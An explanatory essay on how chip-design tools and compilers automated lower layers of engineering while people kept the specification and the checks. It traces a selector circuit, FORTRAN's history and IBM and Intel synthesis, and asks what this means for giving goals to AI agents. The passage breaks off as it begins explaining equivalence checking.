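# Human intent in chip design and compilers, and what it suggests for specifying goals to AI agents

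## What does design automation automate, and what does it leave to people?

Design automation is the use of software to carry out steps of engineering design that people would otherwise do by hand. In the chip industry, this software turns a written description of a circuit into logic gates, then turns the gates into the shapes that a factory prints on silicon. Compilers similarly translate source code, which people can read, into instructions that a processor executes. In both fields, people still decide what the system should do and check that it does, although software now does much of the checking.

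### From a sentence to a chip

An engineer might want a circuit with three inputs, a, b and s, and one output, y, each carrying 0 or 1, where y equals a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. Engineers call this circuit a selector, or multiplexer. The intent is what the engineer wants, whether or not anyone writes it down.

To get a chip, the engineer writes the wish as code in a hardware description language such as SystemVerilog:

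```
assign y = s ? a : b;
```

The part after the equals sign means "a if s is 1, otherwise b". This line describes the circuit at the register-transfer level, or RTL. RTL code gives the value that each storage element on the chip holds after each clock tick and the logic that produces that value. The selector has no storage, so it needs only one line of logic. RTL looks like a program, but a chip does not work through it line by line. In *Week 11 Part 1*, a set of Harvard course notes, Janapa Reddi and Tschand suggest that software engineers picture every variable as a wire and every operation as a gate, all active at once.

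From here on software takes over. Logic synthesis is the automatic translation of RTL into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A straightforward netlist for the selector has one NOT gate, two AND gates and one OR gate:

y = (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b)

When s is 1, the left-hand bracket equals a and the right-hand bracket is 0. When s is 0, the left-hand bracket is 0 and the right-hand bracket equals b.

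A synthesis tool can replace the gates a designer wrote with different ones. *RTL Synthesis* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, follows the line of code `(a & ~b) | (~a & b)` through a commercial tool. The expression contains five logical operations, but the tool returned a single ready-made gate with an area of 2.736 square micrometres and a delay of 156 picoseconds. The lecturers had set a limit of 10,000 picoseconds in a separate constraints file, because RTL describes what a circuit computes but not how fast it must be.

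Ready-made gates like these, called standard cells, come in libraries, and the selector is common enough to have its own cells. The data sheet *mxn2 standard cell family* gives the same formula as above and offers two designs for it in a 0.13-micrometre process. One is 3.52 micrometres wide and takes roughly 120 picoseconds to respond to a change in s, not counting the delay added by the wire it drives. The other is 50% wider and takes less than 60 picoseconds. The engineer's line of RTL doesn't specify which one to use. The tool selects one to fit the limits on speed, area and power. Janapa Reddi and Tschand put the number of possible netlists for one piece of RTL in the billions.

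Selectors can also appear in a netlist when the RTL doesn't mention them. In the University of Cambridge's *Synthesis Example*, the RTL contains one "if" and describes a two-bit counter that advances only while an enabling signal is 1. Two of the netlist's six cells are selectors, each passing on either the next value of a bit or its old one.

Gates are made of transistors, which act as electrically controlled switches. SkyWater PDK (2020), the published design kit for an American chip factory, lists twelve transistors in one selector cell. Two of them make an inverted copy of s. Eight form two branches, one active when s is 1 and the other when s is 0. Both branches connect to an internal wire, and the active one puts the opposite of the selected value on it. The last two transistors invert that value again and drive the output. These two are wider than the rest (1 and 0.65 micrometres,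 compared with 0.42) because they have to supply current to whatever comes next.

The lowest-level description is the layout, the geometry of the cell. The kit's page for the selector, *sky130_fd_sc_hdll__mux2*, has layout drawings in three sizes. Other programs place each cell on the chip and route the wires between cells. The factory receives a file, often gigabytes in size, that lists every shape on every layer of the chip.

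RTL, netlist, transistors and layout are abstraction layers, which are levels of description that each hide the details of the level below. The engineer who wrote the selector's one line didn't need to know about its twelve transistors.

### The same line in a program

Without the word `assign`, the selector's RTL is also a valid line of C, a programming language:

```
y = s ? a : b;
```

For a 64-bit Arm processor, a compiler can turn it into two instructions. Suppose that s, a and b sit in the processor's registers w0, w1 and w2:

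```
cmp   w0, #0
csel  w0, w1, w2, ne
```

The first instruction compares s with zero. The second, `csel`, puts a into w0 if s is not zero and b if it is. Microsoft's *The AArch64 processor (aka arm64), part 16* (2022) defines `csel` as "Rd = cond ? Rn : Rm", which is almost the notation of the source code.

As with gates, different sequences of instructions can produce the same result. GitLab's *CSEL (conditional MOV) generation* documents a change to a Pascal compiler. One of its examples is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, which the old compiler translated into a comparison, a jump, a copy and a return, and the new one translates into a comparison, a `csel` and a return. A programmer who recompiles gets the shorter version without editing the source.

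Janapa Reddi and Tschand compare synthesis to compilation but note that mistakes in a chip take far more time and money to fix. A programmer who finds a bug fixes the source and recompiles within seconds. A chip spends three to six months in the factory, and the masks that carry its pattern cost 5 to 10 million dollars for an advanced process. Chip designers therefore have strong reasons to find their mistakes before manufacturing starts.

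### What counts as correct

A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, and an implementation is the circuit or program that has to meet it. A specification is formal if its meaning is exact enough for a machine to check. The English sentence about a, b and s is an informal specification, while the line of RTL is formal.

The same text can be both a specification and an implementation. The RTL implements the English sentence and specifies the netlist. The netlist, in turn, specifies the layout. Before manufacture, a program compares the layout with the netlist to confirm that every connection is present and that no wires touch by accident.

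Each comparison needs one side that engineers take as correct, called the reference model or golden model. For a netlist, engineers usually choose the RTL, which has been the golden model of hardware design for 40 years, according to WPI. Comparing the netlist against the RTL will find faults in the netlist, but not faults that the RTL already contains.

Verification means checking an implementation against its specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes verification methods by the inputs they cover: tests cover a finite number, checks built into a running program cover whatever arrives, and proofs cover all possible inputs. The distinction hardly matters for the one-bit selector, because its three inputs have only eight combinations and an engineer can try them all. If a and b were 64 bits each, there would be 2¹²⁹ combinations, and testing them at a billion a second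 would take about 2 × 10²² years. Engineers therefore rely on equivalence checking, which proves that two descriptions give the same outputs for every allowed input.

Validation means checking that the specification describes what people want. Suppose the engineer who wanted `a` when `s` is 1 mistakenly types `assign y = s ? b : a;`. The synthesis tool translates the line as written, producing a circuit that outputs `b` when `s` is 1.

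| s | a | b | y as the engineer wanted it | y in the mistyped RTL | y in the netlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so verification succeeds. The circuit is still wrong in the four rows where a and b differ.

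The same fault can also enter below the RTL, in the wiring of cells. The SkyWater PDK's selector cell passes on input A1 when s is 1 and input A0 when s is 0. Someone who connects a to A0 and b to A1, in alphabetical order, builds the swapped circuit. Verification catches this mistake if the RTL is correct, but approves the identical circuit if the RTL contains the same swap.

Omissions cause the same trouble as slips. In one of WPI's example circuits, a two-bit input selects either a signal or its inverse, but the code covers every input value except 00. Under the rules of the language, an output with no new value keeps its old one, so the synthesis tool added a storage element to hold it. The lecturers had wanted a circuit without memory. They repaired the specification by adding a default value to the code, which removed the storage element.

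Software could have produced most of the table above, including the last two columns, but it would have needed the engineer to supply the column for what the engineer wanted. Lahiri makes the general point that there is "no oracle" for the correctness of a specification except the user.

### What stays with people, and whether AI agents change it

WPI describes the steps at the lower layers as largely automated and those at the higher layers as largely manual. For instance, a person still decides whether a job needs a custom chip or would run well enough on a standard processor, and WPI calls such early choices extremely hard. People also intervene in the automated layers. Janapa Reddi and Tschand describe engineers who sketch where the large blocks of a chip should go before the placement program runs, and who make a judgement call at the end because no set of models and simulations covers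 everything that real silicon can do.

AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results, could change how much of the work is left to people. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such agents in chip design, ranks automation by who is in charge. At the level that includes logic synthesis, people lay out the sequence of steps and tools solve the problems within it. At the highest level, which the survey places in the future, "AI drives flow, Human defines intent".

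In programming, much of this shift has already happened. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites a rough estimate from the evaluation group METR that a leading model of early 2026 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models were still improving fast. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the new production code the company merges, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude* (Ghosh, 2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026).

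Chip designers and programmers automated the lower layers of their work and kept the top layer and the checks for themselves. Can people who give goals to AI agents do the same? In the selector example, the top layer was one exact line, so a program could compare everything beneath with it. A plain English request to tidy up a company's billing system includes no such line. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". In the selector, that gap was two letters in the wrong order, which an engineer could find by reading eight rows.

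## How did compilers take over the writing of machine code?

Until the mid-1950s, programmers chose almost every machine instruction themselves. They wrote either machine code, the numbers that a processor executes, or assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name such as `cmp`. FORTRAN, which IBM released in April 1957, took over most of this work. Programmers wrote formulas and loops in FORTRAN, and a compiler translated them into instructions for the IBM 704, a large scientific computer. John Backus led the project and later wrote much of its history.

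### Programming as an art

Programmers before 1954 regarded their work as a "complex, creative art", and Backus (1981) agreed in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*. Their computers were awkward to use. Some could perform AND but not OR. An IBM machine of the late 1940s could store only 150 numbers and had to read the rest from loops of paper tape. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus (1976) described an intermittent error on this machine that occurred because someone had glued a tape into a Möbius strip, so every second pass fed the numbers in backwards.

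Backus compared the programmers to a priesthood. They welcomed help with clerical drudgery but scorned plans to let more people program. He quoted a 1954 article reporting that many professional users "strongly opposed the use of decimal numbers".

This account comes from the winning side. Backus called his own impressions "definitely biased", and an old letter showed him that he had misremembered for years where FORTRAN's algebraic notation came from. A former opponent partly confirms the account, though. In Backus's *Transcript of Presentation*, the record of a 1978 talk, the session's chairman admits he was still "steadfastly resisting" algebraic languages in 1959.

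The sceptics also had good evidence, because early "automatic programming" systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Many were interpreters, which imitate a machine that is easier to program and carry out each of its instructions as several real ones. Backus had developed one himself, Speedcoding, for the IBM 701. It supplied floating-point arithmetic (numbers in a form like scientific notation), which the 701 lacked. In *The IBM 701 Speedcoding System*, he reported in 1953 that programmers could often finish in a few hours a job that might otherwise take two weeks. He conceded that the programs ran more slowly, but argued that they could still be cheaper overall, because programming and testing often made up 50 to 75% of a computing centre's costs.

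At MIT, Laning and Zierler had a compiler for algebraic formulas running by January 1954, but hardly anyone noticed. Backus blamed the "priesthood" of programmers. But the system also made programs run about ten times slower, partly because its computer had so little memory, and the slowdown alone could have put people off.

### Why FORTRAN had to be fast

Backus proposed FORTRAN to his manager in late 1953, mainly on economic grounds. The programmers at a computing centre cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Cheaper computers would make programming an even larger share of the total cost.

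The 704 made the task harder. Earlier systems could waste time on loops and addresses without anyone noticing, because floating-point routines took up most of the running time. The 704 had built-in floating-point arithmetic that ran ten times faster, which made this waste noticeable. Backus and his colleagues believed that if FORTRAN's code ran only half as fast as hand-written code in its first months, "acceptance of our system would be in serious danger". They therefore treated the language as the easy part and put most of their effort into the compiler.

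Their treatment of tables of numbers shows what this involved. Suppose a program has a table A with 20 rows and 20 columns and needs the sum of row 3:

```
      SUM = 0.0
      DO 5 J = 1, 20
    5 SUM = SUM + A(3,J)
```

The DO statement repeats the line numbered 5 with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 20. On each pass, the machine has to find A(3,J) in its store, which holds the table column by column. Counting from 0 at the first element, A(I,J) is at position

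(I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1)

because every earlier column takes up 20 places. A simple translation would work out this formula, including the multiplication, on every pass. A good programmer would notice that the positions for row 3 are 2, 22, 42 and so on, and would just add 20 each time.

The FORTRAN compiler produced the programmer's version. It used the 704's index registers, which hold numbers that the processor uses to adjust the address in an instruction, so one instruction can fetch a different element on every pass. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, the 1957 paper on the compiler by Backus, Beeber and colleagues, gave the rule for tables with three subscripts. For A(2\*I+1, 4\*J+3, 6\*K+5), raising K by n moves the position by 6 × d₁ × d₂ × n, where d₁ and d₂ are the table's first two dimensions. If both are 20, raising K by 1 moves it 2,400 places.

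The shortcut works only if the subscripts change in regular steps. In *FORTRAN*, Backus and Heising (1964) gave the example of a loop containing `J = J + F(K)`, where the compiler would have to work out how both K and F behave. The team decided not to attempt this, so the compiler used the shortcut only for subscripts controlled by a DO statement and calculated other positions from scratch. Programmers could therefore tell from the source code which loops would run fast.

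The 704 had three index registers, so the compiler first wrote code for an imaginary 704 with as many as it needed. Another part, by Lois Haibt, simulated the program with random numbers to estimate how often each stretch would run. Sheldon Best's part then fitted the code to the three real registers, keeping the extra loading and storing out of the stretches expected to run most often, as far as possible. This could waste time. Backus and Heising recalled an early program that took 20 minutes to compile, ten of which were spent assigning index registers, although the program didn't need any.

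The compiler's output surprised even the people who wrote it. The same DO statement could produce no instructions in one program and several scattered groups of them in another. Backus said the team would often suspect a mistake, study the code carefully and find that it was correct.

### The 1957 case history

The FORTRAN compiler took two and a half years and 18 man-years of work to build. In their 1957 paper, Backus and colleagues gave the example of a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and wrote a program in four hours, using 47 statements. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster.

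The paper warned that a single case like this "seldom gives a good measure" of a system's usefulness, particularly when the system's makers choose it. The three days are a guess, because nobody wrote the program by hand. If a day means eight hours, coding went about six times faster, near the low end of the paper's estimate of 4 to 20 times across early programs. The program was also unusual in producing about 21 instructions per statement. The following year, Backus's *Automatic Programming* put the average at seven.

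Broader evidence soon came from the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming firm. Backus cited its records of many jobs in FORTRAN and many in assembly language, which showed that a working instruction cost about a quarter as much in FORTRAN. The jobs were different, so some of the gap may reflect how hard they were. Cost per instruction would also make a compiler look better if it produced needlessly long code, but Backus reported that programs were about the same length either way.

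General Motors also measured the savings. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, Ryckman said that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding there by a factor of 5 to 10, and the total cost, including computer time, by a factor of 2.5.

The program in the case history gave wrong results when it first ran. The programmer studied the results, without looking at the contents of the machine's memory, and traced the fault to one of the 47 statements. The programmer rewrote that statement and recompiled the program, which then worked. The compiler had accurately translated a mistake, as the synthesis tool did with the mistyped selector.

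Backus and colleagues made it a general rule that "it is only necessary to obtain a correct FORTRAN-language program", and they handled compiler faults separately. To find a mistake, a programmer could add PRINT statements to the source and compare the printed values with known or hand-calculated ones.

IBM (1954) wrote in its preliminary report that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". It suggested checking a program by working backwards from the FORTRAN text to the problem's specifications and seeing whether they matched. Backus later called the FORTRAN team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging.

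### What programmers kept, and how they could overrule the compiler

IBM estimated in 1954 that less than 25 cents of every dollar spent on solving a problem went to analysis and programming, meaning the planning before coding. FORTRAN left this planning to people, who still chose the algorithm, the size of each table and which variables should share storage.

Numerical choices stayed with them as well. One example in the 1957 paper computes a root of a quadratic equation:

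```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

The compiler produced code that calculated B/2.0 only once and squared it by multiplication. If the programmer had written the exponent as 2.0 instead of 2, the program would have used a slower routine for general powers. The compiler also didn't look for a different formula when rounding errors made this one inaccurate.

Programmers usually could not mix whole numbers and floating-point numbers in one expression. Converting between them took extra instructions, and the team wanted programmers to know about these and ask for them explicitly.

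Programmers who thought they could do better than the compiler had several ways to step in. They could give it hints, such as a FREQUENCY statement estimating how often the program would take each branch. They could bracket a repeated product, as in `(A*B)*C`, so that the compiler would calculate `A*B` only once. The designers also planned an option to output assembly language, which a programmer could alter before turning it into machine code.

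FORTRAN II, released in 1958, let programmers write part of a job in assembly language and call it from FORTRAN. FORTRAN III let them put IBM 704 machine instructions between the lines of FORTRAN source. Only about 20 sites received it, and it fell out of use along with the 704 because such programs depended on that machine's instructions.

Backus came to think that programmers still had to specify too much detail. By 1981 he was complaining that conventional languages "keep our noses pressed in the dirt of address computation". He wanted programmers to describe the overall result instead, but thought a more powerful language would catch on only if its programs ran at a reasonable cost.

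### How the resistance ended

Early users had to judge the compiler by test runs, because formal proofs about compilers came much later. In April 1957 a group at Westinghouse received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards and guessed that it was FORTRAN. They fed in the cards with a test program, and the machine printed an error message about a missing comma. After fixing it, they got 28 pages of results, which were correct except for a few layout errors.

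Other users had more trouble. They reported bugs to IBM by telegram, post and telephone until late that summer, and the team mailed correction cards to every site. Ryckman remembered "many translation errors" at General Motors, where people read the compiler's output for fun, to "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". Even so, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the work on the company's 704 within eight months.

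Backus and Heising wrote that users "inspected the object programs, found them acceptable" and slowly began to rely on the system more. An object program is the machine code that a compiler produces. Reading one could show that the compiler had handled that program well, but not that it would handle the next one, so confidence about new programs had to come from the growing number that had already worked.

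Savings gave people a reason to accept the remaining risk. When a former sceptic asks in Lee and Backus's *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* why such a hostile audience changed its mind so quickly, Backus replies that "mainly it was economics". A survey of 26 sites in April 1958 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that autumn, FORTRAN was producing over half of the instructions for about 66 machines.

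Reading the output also became less practical. An early FORTRAN program of more than 1,000 statements could become 7,500 instructions, in an order that surprised even the people who wrote the compiler. Reading them all would have taken much of the time that FORTRAN saved. Programmers could usually find their mistakes in the source anyway.

FORTRAN also spread to other computers. By 1958, 265 sites with the smaller IBM 650 had asked for a version of the translator, and IBM had nearly finished compilers for two more models. The same source could now become different machine code on each model, so someone who had learned to read 704 instructions would have to learn a different set for another machine.

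According to Backus and Heising, few people by 1964 still feared that inefficient code would keep a language from being accepted. General Motors eventually used FORTRAN for virtually all its computing. The habit of reading compiler output faded gradually. Today, most programmers never look at it, and those who do are mainly writing compilers, tuning code for speed or searching for security flaws.

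## How did chip designers move from drawing transistors to writing code?

Chip designers stopped working at the lowest level about 25 years after programmers did. In the late 1970s, Intel's engineers were still drawing individual transistors by hand. By 1989 the company was selling the 486, a processor with control circuits that software had generated from written code. IBM's mainframe designers had made the same change a few years earlier, in a different way.

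Most of this history comes from people who built the tools. The Intel part comes from *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, in which Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues warn that their account is "prone to errors of memory". The IBM part comes partly from interviews given some 30 years later, though papers from the time confirm much of it.

### Pencil, paper and the 8087

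Intel's first design software was left over from its work on memory chips. Draftsmen used it to store and check the shapes that make up a chip. Engineers designed the logic with pencil and paper, one transistor at a time, and could simulate only a few hundred transistors at once, while the 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000.

Some engineers wanted to draw gates instead, but the layout designers preferred transistors, which matched the shapes they had to draw. Their preference made sense because each gate needed its own transistor sizes. In NMOS, the process Intel used, one transistor pulls a gate's output towards 1 while others pull it towards 0, and the gate works only if the others are strong enough to overcome the first. Engineers also used space-saving tricks that didn't correspond to any standard gate. In the mid-1970s, Intel wrote a gate-level simulator, and the 8086 team translated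 their drawings into its gates. The attempt failed because the gates didn't match the real circuits and the simulator produced too many irrelevant timing warnings.

Engineers working on the 8087, a chip that did arithmetic for the 8086, read the transistor drawings, worked out what the circuits did and wrote it down in FORTRAN, an ordinary programming language. The program was one of Intel's first RTL models, and the team used it to debug the chip's microcode, the low-level program stored on the chip. But the drawings were still the design, and a model that matched them would have copied any mistake in them.

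Intel reversed the order with the 80286, released in 1982. The team wrote the RTL first, and people translated it by hand into drawings of gates and transistors. They then simulated the drawings and compared each signal with the RTL at each clock tick. The comparison was slow and could find a mistake only if the simulated inputs exposed it. Every design change also meant editing both the RTL and the drawings.

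### Designing everything twice at IBM

The designers of IBM's 3081 mainframe also described every chip twice, but they had software that could prove the two descriptions equal.

Designers first drew flowcharts of what the chip should do. In a typical one, if a register held a certain value and a certain signal arrived, the chip should do a calculation and store the result. They then listed the gates and the connections between them in a second language. John Darringer, who led IBM's work on synthesis, remembers designers complaining that they had to design the machine twice (*Oral History of John Darringer*, Computer History Museum, 2010). His colleague Bill Joyner remembers the same complaint (*Oral History of William H. “Bill” Joyner, Jr*, Computer History Museum, 2014).

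The extra work let the team simulate the flowcharts before anyone had designed the gates. According to *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000), simulation found 84% of the 3081's logic design problems before the hardware existed. This only helped if the gates matched the flowcharts. A program called SAS (Static Analysis System) proved that they did, so the designers didn't have to repeat the simulations on the gates.

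After SAS, IBM had chips with a formal specification and a set of gates known to match it. Darringer says this prompted his next question: "why can't I generate the structure from the behavioral?"

Software was already doing a crude version of this. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981) explained that the check translated the flowchart into simple gates and compared them with the designer's. The software did not try to suit these gates to a real chip. The hard part of synthesis was therefore producing gates that were good enough to build. Darringer had run into this problem in his 1969 doctoral thesis, for which he generated hardware from a program-like description. He thought the result had at least twice as many gates as it should have.

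### Beating a designer by one circuit

Existing methods for simplifying logic worked on formulas with two levels, a layer of ANDs feeding a layer of ORs. Putting a formula in this form can make it much larger. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1 can be built as a chain of 19 gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The same circuit needs 2¹⁹ ANDs, or 524,288, when written in two levels. A signal in IBM's chips might pass through 20 or 30 gates in a row, so converting their logic to two levels was impractical.

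Darringer looked for small improvements instead, as an optimising compiler does. His method translated the flowchart into basic logic, then into NAND gates (which output 0 only when all their inputs are 1), and finally into the circuits available on the chip. At each stage it looked for local changes that simplified the circuit without altering its behaviour.

The selector shows how this works. An AND can be built as a NAND followed by a NOT, and an OR as a NAND with a NOT on each input. Translating (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b) piece by piece gives:

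```
NAND( NOT NOT NAND(s, a),  NOT NOT NAND(NOT s, b) )
```

This has three NANDs and five NOTs. Two NOTs in a row cancel out, so a program that knows this rule can remove four of them:

```
NAND( NAND(s, a),  NAND(NOT s, b) )
```

Eight gates have become four, and the output is the same for every input.

Managers told Darringer that others had tried synthesis and it couldn't be done. He worked through one simple chip by hand, which persuaded a few of them to let him start a project. Joyner and then Louise Trevillyan, who had worked on an optimising compiler, joined him. By about 1979 their program had produced three chips, one with a single circuit fewer than the designer's own version. The designer didn't believe it and went through all 20 or 25 pages of diagrams. He complained that they were unreadable but agreed that the program had won. Darringer admits that his team had spent far more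 time on the chip than the designer had.

One circuit on one chip is thin evidence that software was better than people. But Darringer and colleagues point out that the designers' own work wasn't optimal either, so the program only had to meet the same requirements for speed, size and testing. Priorities were also shifting in the program's favour. Joyner, Berman and colleagues (1981) wrote in *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations* that the cost of changing a chip had made correctness more important and the number of circuits less important.

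The team's big chance came from a project that needed about 100 chips and had started late without enough staff. The project's manager decided to try the team's new program, the Logic Synthesis System (LSS). The researchers visited every week and heard questions like "Why is your program generating this junk?" Darringer says LSS eventually produced 96 of the 100 chips completely automatically. A paper from the time, *LSS* (Darringer, 1984), gives a slightly lower figure, 90% of more than a hundred chip parts. It attributes the result to the local changes and to the designers, who taught the team how they worked.

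LSS also fitted into the way designers already worked. Joyner told the Computer History Museum that earlier researchers had asked designers to learn a new language and the designers had refused. LSS translated between two languages they already used, from the flowchart language to the gate language.

Darringer recalls that nearly every IBM chip went through LSS by the late 1980s, although people sometimes had to fix the results. A trivial change to the specification could produce completely different gates, which was a lasting annoyance. Later versions compared the old and new specifications and kept the gates for the parts that hadn't changed.

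### Intel hands over the control logic

Intel began work on the 386 in 1982 and switched from the NMOS manufacturing process to CMOS. A CMOS gate's output reaches a full 0 or 1 whatever the sizes of its transistors, so engineers could design a gate once and reuse it. This made it practical to build from a library of standard cells. It also made it practical to use software from the University of California, Berkeley that simplified the logic and arranged the cells.

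The Berkeley program that arranged them was called TimberWolf. It tried random moves, such as swapping two cells, and kept those that improved the layout, for example by shortening the wires. It also kept some that made things worse, because a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck in a poor arrangement. The method is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. In its usual form, the program accepts a move that raises the cost by Δ with probability

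e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the program runs. If Δ is 10, the program accepts the move 37% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 2. Gelsinger and colleagues thought the idea looked "rather chaotic at best", but it worked well.

The results were good enough for Intel to use these tools on most of the 386's control logic, which determines what the rest of the chip does at each step. People still designed the datapaths, the circuits that move numbers and calculate with them.

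The 486 had 1.2 million transistors, more than four times as many as the 386. Intel doubted that it could afford, find and manage enough engineers to design it the old way, so it set out to go from RTL to layout without hand-drawn circuits for the control logic. The software first separated the storage elements from the logic between them. It passed each block of logic to MIS, another Berkeley program, which simplified it into generic NAND gates. Further steps replaced the gates with cells from Intel's library, placed the cells and connected them.

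Graduate students were still writing MIS. Gene Hill, who ran microprocessor development, considered running a safer plan alongside and asked Gary Gannot, Intel's representative at Berkeley, whether the students' code was reliable enough. Gannot had worked on MIS and was proud of it, so he immediately said yes, and Hill went ahead.

Intel used the system only for the 486's control logic. Engineers still drew the datapaths by hand to make them small and fast. IBM went back to drawing more circuits by hand in the mid-1990s because it worried that automation was making its chips slower. Darringer told the Computer History Museum that by 2010 synthesis was replacing much of that work too.

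### What designers had to give up

Automation worked only because designers accepted limits on the circuits they could use. The most important was synchronous clocking, in which storage elements change only when a clock ticks. Between ticks, signals pass through the gates and may flicker, which does no harm as long as they settle before the next tick.

Engineers could then treat function and timing as separate problems. RTL gives the settled values, as if the gates took no time. A separate check determines whether the slowest path settles before the next tick. If it takes 50 nanoseconds, for example, the clock can tick at most 20 million times a second. Engineers had previously checked function and timing together by simulating the signals in detail. IBM's simulators ran 10 to 100 times faster once they could ignore what happened between ticks. Synthesis became easier too, because each block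 of gates between storage elements was a formula, like the selector, and software could rewrite it without accounting for when each signal arrived.

Gelsinger and colleagues say that Intel's approach was inspired by Mead and Conway's *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, a 1980 textbook on chip design. IBM adopted its clocking rules for a different reason. Case and colleagues describe them as a way to make it easier to generate tests for chips. The rules let engineers load a value into any storage element and read it out again, and they forbade one storage element from feeding another directly on the same clock signal. They also helped with timing analysis and with proofs that two circuits matched.

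Separating the two problems didn't solve the timing problem. Intel's engineers found most of the 286's slow paths only after the chip had been made, by stretching one clock pulse at a time, such as the 49th, to see whether a failure went away. Other companies that made the 286 soon found ways to speed it up, which embarrassed Intel into writing software that found slow paths before manufacture.

Standard cells met more resistance. Jim Nadir had to create one library for all of Intel, but every project wanted its own cells. Gelsinger and colleagues call this "one of the more difficult and political assignments" in the company. IBM had settled a similar question decades earlier. Kloomok, Case and Graff (1958) wrote in *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* that a standard set of circuit cards made automating design work practical.

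Designers' objections resembled those of FORTRAN's early critics. Joyner remembers designers who saw their work as an art that no tool could replace. Gelsinger and colleagues say designers didn't want to lose their habits or their "control of details". The designers did give something up, because clever NMOS circuits usually packed more onto a chip. CMOS made such tricks less valuable just as chips were becoming too large for people to design by hand.

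### Did checking come first?

Gelsinger and colleagues say that at each level engineers typically automated verification first, because it was the most painful part, and synthesis much later. Darringer's story about SAS fits this pattern, but other cases don't.

| Step | When software took it over | How people checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Flowcharts to gates at IBM | First trials in 1978–79, production in about 1982 | SAS was already proving that hand-designed gates matched |
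| RTL to gates at Intel | 386 and 486, in the 1980s | Simulation from the 286 onwards, with formal proof only from the Pentium |
| Placement and wiring at IBM | Wiring from the late 1950s, placement from the mid-1960s | Automatic checkers for chip layouts arrived in the 1970s |
| FORTRAN to machine code | 1957 | Test runs and reading the output, with formal proofs much later |

IBM's SAS almost certainly came before LSS, although Darringer and colleagues list both as entering production in 1982. They also say that the 3081's designers relied on SAS, and Case and colleagues had described this kind of check in print by September 1981.

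At Intel, the claim holds only if verification includes simulation, because formal verification came after synthesis. With the Pentium, Intel formally checked for the first time that hand-drawn circuits matched the RTL, using a tool its engineers built partly from the synthesis software.

In placement and wiring, however, automation came before programs that checked the results. Kloomok and colleagues described a program that checked the engineers' logic before another program worked out the wiring, but it didn't check the wiring itself. IBM had a fully automated system for placing and wiring chips and boards by 1972. According to Darringer and colleagues, its first program for comparing a chip's layout with its circuit diagram came in 1974.

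One likely reason is that wiring was easier to specify. The logic diagram already showed which pins to connect, and the parts sat on a regular grid. Intel's draftsmen, by contrast, drew irregular shapes, which software could check long before it could produce a layout as compact. Wiring mistakes were also easier to fix, because workers could add a missing wire to a circuit board by hand but couldn't repair a chip.

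By the same reasoning, programmers could start using the FORTRAN compiler and find its faults as they went, because recompiling took only minutes.

The check therefore commonly came before the automation where mistakes were expensive and people were already doing the work by hand. They needed the check to catch their own mistakes, so it already existed when software took over. SAS also depended on formal specifications, which designers had to write for every chip. These may have mattered more to LSS than the proofs did, because they gave LSS something to start from.

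The check remained useful afterwards. Designers suggested to Joyner that synthesised gates were correct by construction and needed no checking, but he says his team was "never quite sure of that". IBM kept using SAS for its ES/9000 mainframes, whose chips were largely synthesised.

### Synthesis goes on sale

Like Intel and IBM, Bell Labs had its own system. *CONES* (1986) turned descriptions written in C into standard cells and other kinds of circuit, and Bell Labs had tried it on four production designs. At General Electric, a group wrote a synthesis program called SOCRATES for the company's own chips. When GE lost interest in semiconductors, one of the group, Aart de Geus, founded a company in 1986, soon renamed Synopsys, to sell synthesis software.

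EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 4* quotes de Geus on a demonstration at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Sun supplied a circuit its engineers had already designed, and within minutes the program produced a version that was 30% smaller and 30% faster. The engineers said it had to be wrong and took it away to check, then came back two or three weeks later and said it worked. De Geus was selling the product and may have remembered his best demonstration, but the engineers' reaction resembles the one at IBM.

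## How does an equivalence checker prove that two circuits behave the same?

An equivalence checker looks for an input that makes the outputs of two circuits differ. If it finds one, it reports that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent. It can often prove in minutes what took Sun's engineers weeks to check, but on hard problems it may run out of time or memory and give no answer.

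### Joining two circuits into one

Suppose someone has added a third term to the selector:

```
y = (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b)
z = (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b) OR (a AND b)
```

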